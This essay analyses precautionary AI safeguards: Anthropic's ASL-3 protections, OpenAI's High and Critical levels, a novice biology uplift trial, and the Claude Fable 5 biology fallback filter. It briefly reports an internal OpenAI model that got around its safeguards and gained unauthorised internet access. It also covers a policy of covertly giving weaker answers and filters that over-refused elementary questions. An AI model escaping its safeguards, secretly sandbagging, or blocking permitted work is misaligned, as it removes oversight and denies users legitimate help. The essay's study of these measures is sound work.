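Anthropic had reasons for the decision besides the tests. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching its previous model that its next most advanced one would have stronger protections, even if it had not found them necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready before they were needed and expected the first version to need improvement. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said the fear was that a novice terrorist could make a much more destructive weapon. The company was not certain of this danger but had not ruled it out.

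The decision is easy to defend if the safeguards are cheap. Suppose they cost $100 million a year, including lost business, and a successful attack would do $1 trillion of damage. They are worthwhile if they lower the annual chance of an attack by more than 1 in 10,000. If there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, and the safeguards would stop half of the attacks it made possible, they meet that threshold if a dangerous model without them would have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an attack each year. These figures are illustrative, but they show that even a modest suspicion can justify a precaution that leaves the model available.

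ASL-3 added two sets of measures. The first set was meant to prevent misuse. Anthropic used separate AI models, called classifiers, to read Opus 4's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material, at first only material related to biological weapons. The classifiers were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which reliably get past a model's defences and could let someone extract help over a long project. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, searched past conversations for them, and planned to repair the classifiers within days or weeks of finding one. Because the classifiers inevitably block some legitimate work, Anthropic could exempt vetted organisations.

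The other measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that define it, because a thief could run a stolen copy without any classifiers. Anthropic added more than 100 controls, including a rule that a second person must approve an employee's access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. Copying a terabyte of weights would take about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second and nearly 12 days at 1 megabyte a second, so a lower limit gives the company more time to notice a theft.

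ASL-3 does not cover attacks by sophisticated insiders or by states that specifically target Anthropic, because Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4 would not meaningfully increase what such attackers could already do. This exclusion depends on the finding that Opus 4 was well below ASL-4, so the strict default to ASL-3 relied on a confident judgement about ASL-4.

Anthropic called the classification provisional. It said it would keep testing and might return to ASL-2 if it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. It did not say in its announcement what result would settle the question, and the planning trial's result had already fallen within a stated acceptable limit without settling it.

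### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" models

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open new routes to such harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

In July 2025 OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as having High capability in biology. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it still applied the safeguards for that level, including automated monitoring of conversations about biology.

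OpenAI extended the approach to cybersecurity on 5 February 2026 by treating its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as High. According to the model's system card, this was also a precaution. The company increased its monitoring and set up a way for vetted security professionals to get fuller access.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. As a precaution, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, Reuters reported. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the full capabilities for a small group of testers.

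Acting in August made sense because a model that can hack may do damage from its developer's own computers. OpenAI confirmed its suspicion in a later judgement within 25 days, whereas Anthropic had released Opus 4 with the question still open. But OpenAI itself made both judgements about Astra. The Critical label did not stop the release, so the protection depends on whether the restrictions work.

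### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

One experiment has directly tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work related to biological weapons. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks on harmless materials. Together, the tasks resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to have access to either the internet alone or both the internet and AI models. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, included Claude Opus 4 and ran without safety classifiers.

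The main measure was whether people completed the three central tasks. Four of 77 people with AI models did (5.2%), compared with five of 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Some secondary results favoured the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without. In a model fitted afterwards to all five tasks, AI raised success on a typical task by an estimated factor of 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

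The trial was too small because the tasks proved harder than expected. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, both far too high. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with the usual 80% probability would take about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as the trial had.

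The trial weakens the case that the models of mid-2025 turned novices into competent virologists. The models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But the trial doesn't show that Anthropic's precaution was unnecessary. Its upper limit of 2.62 can't be compared directly with Anthropic's line of 2.8, because the first describes laboratory success and the second describes scores for written plans. Hong and colleagues also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps together, and they warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. An average over paid volunteers, mostly undergraduates, may reveal little about the most determined attacker.

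The result doesn't show that the precaution was needed either, since it provides no clear evidence that the models were dangerous. Anthropic's decision should be judged by what it could have known in May 2025. The results appeared nine months later, after developers had released newer models. Unlike the burst pressure of a boiler, which stays much the same while engineers test more shells, the uplift from the best available model can change before a trial ends.

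### Who sets the thresholds

Developers choose the thresholds, run most of the tests, interpret the results, and can change the rules. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the version of Anthropic's policy adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on establishing whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on overall assessments of risk. The policy also requires regular Risk Reports covering all the company's models.

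There is a good case for this change. The planning trial shows how arbitrary a single threshold can be, and an overall assessment can take account of the safeguards and the number of likely attackers. But an overall assessment is also harder for outsiders to contradict. Critics could point out under the older rule that Anthropic had not ruled a danger out, but now they have to dispute how much weight Anthropic gave to each piece of evidence.

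Revising a threshold can be legitimate. Hong and colleagues lowered the standard for success in one of their tasks after the trial ended, but before anyone analysing the data knew which participants had used AI. A developer lacks that safeguard if it revises a threshold knowing which model it wants to release. Independent auditors could provide some protection. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports audits but asks who would choose the auditors and decide what a risk report must contain, since a company could satisfy a weak requirement without revealing much.

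### When ruling out becomes impossible

A second objection is that the rule will eventually apply to every model. Rule-out tests work only while harmless models fail them. If harmless models in the earlier example passed 90% of the time instead of 40%, a pass would raise the probability of danger from 10% to only 11%, making the test almost useless. Harmless models may already be passing one of Anthropic's tests, a set of virology questions on which experts average 22.1%. The model before Opus 4 beat that score, and Anthropic still judged it to be safely below the threshold.

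Defenders can answer that a rule may be worth having even if it applies to every new model, just as brakes are worth requiring on every car. If the safeguards for one level are not too burdensome, developers can treat them as standard and save their testing for the next level. Sonnet 4 also shows that the rule could still distinguish between two models in 2025.

This answer gets weaker as the safeguards become more restrictive. A developer that adds classifiers whenever it can't rule out danger loses some legitimate use, but one that stops training whenever it can't rule out danger never trains another model. At the higher levels, developers need evidence that can justify going ahead, and the most promising evidence is about how well the safeguards work. Testers can attack a classifier thousands of times without harming anyone, whereas nobody can safely test whether a terrorist would succeed.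 This evidence has limits too. Anthropic's own tests of its classifiers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks.

### The cost of being cautious alone

A strict default can also leave a developer behind its rivals. Suppose two firms each run a 1% risk of causing a disaster that would cost each of them 1,000, and a firm that pauses removes its own risk. Pausing costs a firm 15 if its rival carries on and 5 if both pause. If neither pauses, each expects to lose about 20. A firm that pauses alone expects to lose 25, of which 10 comes from its rival's risk and 15 from lost business. Each firm therefore does better by carrying on if it expects its rival to do the same, even though each would lose only 5 if both paused.

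An agreement to pause together may still fail. If a firm that continues alone gains the 15 that its rival loses, it expects a net gain of 5, even after accounting for its own risk of disaster. Each firm then has a reason to break the agreement unless someone can detect and punish violations.

Anthropic's policy reflects competitive pressure. In 2025 Anthropic described it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. Semafor reported that the February 2026 version dropped the pledge to pause in those circumstances, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change weakens the default where a strict one would hurt the company most. Anthropic can reply that pausing alone might give the lead to a less careful developer, but any developer can make the same argument about its competitors.

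Both companies have nevertheless accepted some delays. According to Business Standard, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

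### The proposals of 30 November 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI published proposals on 30 November to reduce what a company loses by being cautious. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower progress. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes legislation and describes steps that Anthropic is taking on its own.

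Anthropic has put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay, and that the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its systems. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, so the company that wants to proceed is again the one deciding whether it may.

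The company will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it in research to make later models more capable. During the wait, it can use the model for safety research. The wait helps only if problems appear before it ends, as with the interval between volunteers in a drug trial. Amodei recommends that the law require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days.

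Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the legislative principles proposed by Anthropic's CEO. One would let the authorities block the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards do not match its capabilities. Others would require outside testing and audits. These rules would also bind Anthropic's competitors and take the final decision away from the developer.

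OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Anews reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to measure progress. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text:

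perplexity = e^(−average of ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that came next. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. Developers can measure this precisely, but precision does not make it a good guide to danger. A developer that removed virology papers from its training data might greatly reduce a model's ability to help with a biological weapon while hardly changing its perplexity on ordinary text. Two models with the same score could therefore need very different safeguards.

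Constantin notes that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a firm that broke the rules. If shared limits can't be enforced, each firm has the same reason to carry on as before.

The only commitment both companies had already made, to let independent evaluators work inside their offices with access similar to an employee's, has also run into difficulty. In his reply of 2 December, thezvi welcomes what the companies have done but argues that evaluators are not getting the full access promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. He also questions Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, because Amodei does not explain how the company would find that out.

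## The biology filter on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a filter that diverted almost every biology question to a weaker model. The company believed Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and its filter could not yet reliably separate dangerous questions from harmless ones. It therefore restricted a whole subject while leaving the model available for most other uses. Eight weeks later Anthropic retrained the filter, which cut diversions by about 85%. Users had quickly noticed the false alarms, but outsiders still can't tell how many dangerous questions the filter misses.

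### Sending questions to a weaker model

Fable 5 is the public version of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, classifiers screen each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or the engineering of AI models. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged prompt goes automatically to a model from the less capable Opus family. That model was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, but flagged biology questions later went to Claude Opus 5 instead. Anthropic calls the switch a fallback. In other cases, the system refuses the prompt.

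A fallback is a partly closed state. It withholds Fable 5's extra ability in biology but still gives the user an answer, much as a 737 MAX keeps flying after MCAS switches off.

Suppose refusing a harmless user does 1 unit of harm, and answering a malicious user does 100,000. The cost-ratio rule then favours refusing whenever the chance that a user is malicious is above about 1 in 100,000. If the developer instead falls back to a weaker model whose answer is worth 90% as much to the harmless user, the fallback does that user only 0.1 units of harm. It also prevents less harm, because a malicious user gets the weaker model's help too. If that help does half as much damage, the fallback prevents 50,000 units of harm, and its cut-off is 0.1 ÷ 50,000, or 1 in 500,000. A developer that uses fallbacks can therefore justify acting on much weaker suspicion.

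How much users lose to a false alarm changes with each new model. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes an Anthropic executive who said Fable 5 was 10 to 20 points ahead of Opus 4.8. Opus 5 nearly closed the gap on some tests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives scores on a benchmark of scientific research tasks of 29.0% for Opus 5, 24.7% for Fable 5 with its safeguards on, and 52.6% for Fable 5.1, which was released on 1 September. The difference between the first two scores could be due to chance. After that release, researchers probably lost considerably more to a false alarm.

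A fallback also protects people only if the weaker model is safe. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scored 82.6% on designing proteins that bind to a target, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1. Protein design is not a measure of weapons skill, and the public version of Opus 5.5 has safeguards. But as the Opus models improve, they may need a filter almost as strict as the one that diverts questions to them.

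### Why the filter was so broad

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that harmful and beneficial biology often look alike. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. People with harmful aims can pass off dangerous work as ordinary research. Anthropic therefore gave the filter a safety margin that included questions that were very likely harmless. The company expected many false alarms and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic.

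At launch, Anthropic said that all of Fable 5's safeguards together would flag fewer than 5% of sessions. Some of the flagged questions were elementary. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after launch, though the same question soon got a normal answer. According to NDTV Profit (2026), users posted screenshots in July of the filter flagging questions about mitochondria, how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, and the main unanswered questions in cancer research. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before the launch, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". These examples don't show how often the filter made such mistakes.

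As with hospital alarms, most flags will be false if danger is rare. Suppose 1 session in 100,000 is malicious, and the safeguards flag 5% of sessions, including every malicious one. They would then flag 5,000 of every 100,000 sessions, and one of those would be malicious. This is only an illustration, because the malicious share is unknown and the 5% covers hacking and AI development as well as biology.

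Diverting all 5,000 sessions is still worthwhile if letting the malicious one through would do more than about 5,000 times as much harm as a needless fallback. That is easy to believe of a session that might contribute to a biological weapon. But a narrower filter that caught the same session would be better, and these figures alone can't show whether the elementary questions needed to be inside the safety margin.

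### Lost research and lost trust

Critics argued that the filter withheld the model from people doing some of the most valuable work. Anthropic's results suggest how useful it could have been, with nearly half of the protein binders designed by Mythos 5.1 reported to work in laboratory tests, compared with the 10 to 15% typical in the field. A laboratory testing 20 designs would get about ten working binders instead of two or three. This comparison overstates the loss from the filter because diverted researchers could still use Opus, but many could not use the best model at all.

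Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* presents results that the company obtained with a combination of Mythos and Opus models, while acknowledging that it was blocking life-science research in its most capable model. A safety restriction can thus give the company that imposes it a research advantage, even if the company has good reasons for the restriction.

The false alarms also damaged trust. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), some users threatened to cancel their subscriptions, and Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, said the interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that some harmless sessions stopped partway through a task.

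Anthropic replied that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it improved the filter. This is a good argument in the case of people who wanted Fable 5 for other work. Biologists whose questions went to Opus were also little worse off than under a delay, since they would have been using Opus anyway. Those whose tasks were interrupted, or who bought subscriptions hoping to use Fable 5 for biology, are exceptions.

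The reply defends the filter's exact boundary less well. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the release, so it had a commercial reason to launch before the filter was ready. It had warned users that the safeguards would be conservative at first and improve, but it could have tested the filter on more elementary questions before launch at little risk.

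### Should users know when a safeguard acts?

Fable 5 shows users a notice when it sends a biology question to another model. Anthropic originally planned no such notice for requests for help with developing advanced AI. The model's system card, a 319-page safety document, disclosed that Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker answers to these requests without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and said it would avoid helping the people most willing to break its terms of use.

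Goldman describes a backlash that began within hours and included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the policy anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own AI research. The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible, so that users who triggered it would now get Opus 4.8 and know that they had.

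Hiding the safeguard may make it harder for a determined rival to work out where the line is, because he isn't notified when a request crosses it. But it also affects far more than 0.03% of traffic, because a user who gets a poor answer can't tell an honest mistake from a deliberate one and may then distrust any answer on a related subject.

Hidden safeguards also make false alarms harder to correct. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for denying access by default relied on wrongly excluded people noticing and complaining. People could see that the filter had flagged "What is protein?", so they complained. If Fable 5 had given a vague answer instead, they would probably have blamed the model, and Anthropic would have learned less about its filter.

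The notice also has to appear where people will see it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded a fallback in a separate log rather than in the answer, so independent testers had to search the logs to tell whether they were measuring Fable 5 or Opus 4.8.

### The August revision

Anthropic announced the new filter on 7 August, eight weeks after Fable 5's launch. The company had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the rules for which content to allow, to describe harmless uses in more detail. After consulting internal and outside experts, it produced new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. The changes mainly benefit people who ask about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology, and doctors who want help with clinical tasks.

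In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. If the new filter catches everything it should, at least 85% of the original fallbacks were false alarms by the company's later standard. In September, Anthropic described the 85% more narrowly, as a reduction in flags on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, which leaves out flags on professional research.

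A filter can produce fewer false alarms because it separates harmless questions from dangerous ones better or because its threshold for flagging a question is higher. Suppose it scores each question, and the scores of harmless and dangerous questions follow overlapping bell curves of equal width. Suppose also that at launch it flags 90% of harmless biology questions and misses 0.1% of dangerous ones. Raising the threshold alone to cut false alarms by 85% would increase misses to about 24%. If retraining moved the centres of the curves from 1.8 to 4.2 standard deviations apart, the same cut would cause no extra misses.

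Anthropic says its new filter is better at subtle distinctions, and the company's diagram also shows the boundary moving to let more questions through. Retraining could plausibly have improved the filter, but the 85% figure isn't enough to tell how much of the change came from better distinctions and how much from a looser boundary.

### The missing miss rate

Anthropic says it verified that the new filter would "still generally trigger" on harmful research and on dual-use research, which could help or harm people. In the announcement, the company does not give a miss rate or say how many test questions it used or how closely they resembled a real attempt at misuse.

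That rate affects whether the revision is worthwhile. If the original biology filter diverted 2% of sessions, an 85% cut in fallbacks spares 1.7% of all sessions, or 170,000 in every 10 million. If 1 session in 100,000 is malicious, 100 of those 10 million are malicious. If the new filter misses one that the old filter would have caught, the revision is worthwhile as long as that miss does less than 170,000 times as much harm as a needless fallback. If it misses ten, the average miss must do less than 17,000 times as much harm as a needless fallback.

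Anthropic has published more about its earlier filters. Its 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers* tested a filter against 10,000 artificial attacks. With the filter, 4.4% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 86% without it. The filter increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic.

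Comparing these much lower rates with the figure of under 5% for Fable 5 is misleading. The earlier filters targeted a narrower range of dangerous content, while Fable 5's launch safeguards covered almost all of biology and several other subjects. The 5% figure is also a share of sessions, and a long session gives a filter many chances to flag something. If a filter flagged each request independently with a probability of 0.05%, it would flag about 1% of sessions with 20 requests. Still, the papers show that Anthropic can publish rates for both kinds of error without revealing the questions it used.

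Outsiders can find false alarms by asking harmless questions, but misses are harder to measure because a safe test needs dangerous questions and experts who can judge the answers without spreading them. A person who gets dangerous help also has no reason to report it. An independent tester could keep the questions confidential and publish only the miss rate. If the filter caught all 300 dangerous questions in a test, the tester could use the rule of three to estimate a miss rate below about 1%, provided the questions resembled those a real attacker would ask.

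Anthropic commissioned two outside organisations to test Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found no comparable disclosure for chemical and biological risks, although Anthropic had given outsiders access to a near-final version of the model to assess other dangers. That criticism is more about the assessment of the model's abilities than about the filter, but outsiders have to take Anthropic's word on both.

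Evidence from real use is ambiguous too. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that Anthropic said in September it had found about 35 research efforts of possible concern in 30 days of activity. The company could not be certain whether the people involved intended harm, so this count can't establish how many sessions are malicious. A search of past conversations can also miss misuse that the searchers don't recognise.

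Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the source of these figures, covers notable cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Only one involved a Fable or Mythos model, and it was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. This could mean that the filter worked, that people with harmful aims chose less restricted models, or that Anthropic didn't detect their use of Fable. Fable 5 was also available for only about two of the nine months. The rest of the cases involved other Claude models, including the Opus family that receives Fable's diverted questions, so a fallback still leaves some risk.

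### Vetted access for researchers

The August revision left professional biology research and drug development restricted. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic planned to check who researchers were before giving them access, since a question's purpose is often impossible to tell from its wording.

Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced on 27 August that the first participants had enrolled in an access programme developed with the US government. The programme offers Mythos with safeguards suited to professional life-science research and keeps the other safeguards in place. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. By November, life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2. Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse, so it can look afterwards for misuse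 that its safeguards missed.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a scheme that gives selected institutions a less restricted version of the company's services. Applicants must already have a service agreement with OpenAI. The company considers their governance, biosafety and security before granting access. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for legitimate researchers. Requiring an institutional agreement makes it easier to hold someone responsible, but it may exclude independent scientists and small laboratories.

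Vetting users can justify looser controls because it lowers the chance that a session is malicious. If vetting reduced that chance from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million, the chance for an ordinary session would be well below the cut-off of 1 in 500,000 in the earlier example. But a missed malicious request could do more harm, because a trained biologist can do more with the answer than a novice can.

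Professional credentials are also an imperfect guide to intent. The five biology cases that Anthropic described in September involved working scientists. One wanted help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better able to escape the immune system, and Anthropic found signs that the work was for a military research body, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. Anthropic banned the accounts without waiting to be certain of the users' purpose. If any of these researchers had legitimate aims, a ban harmed them far more than a fallback would have.
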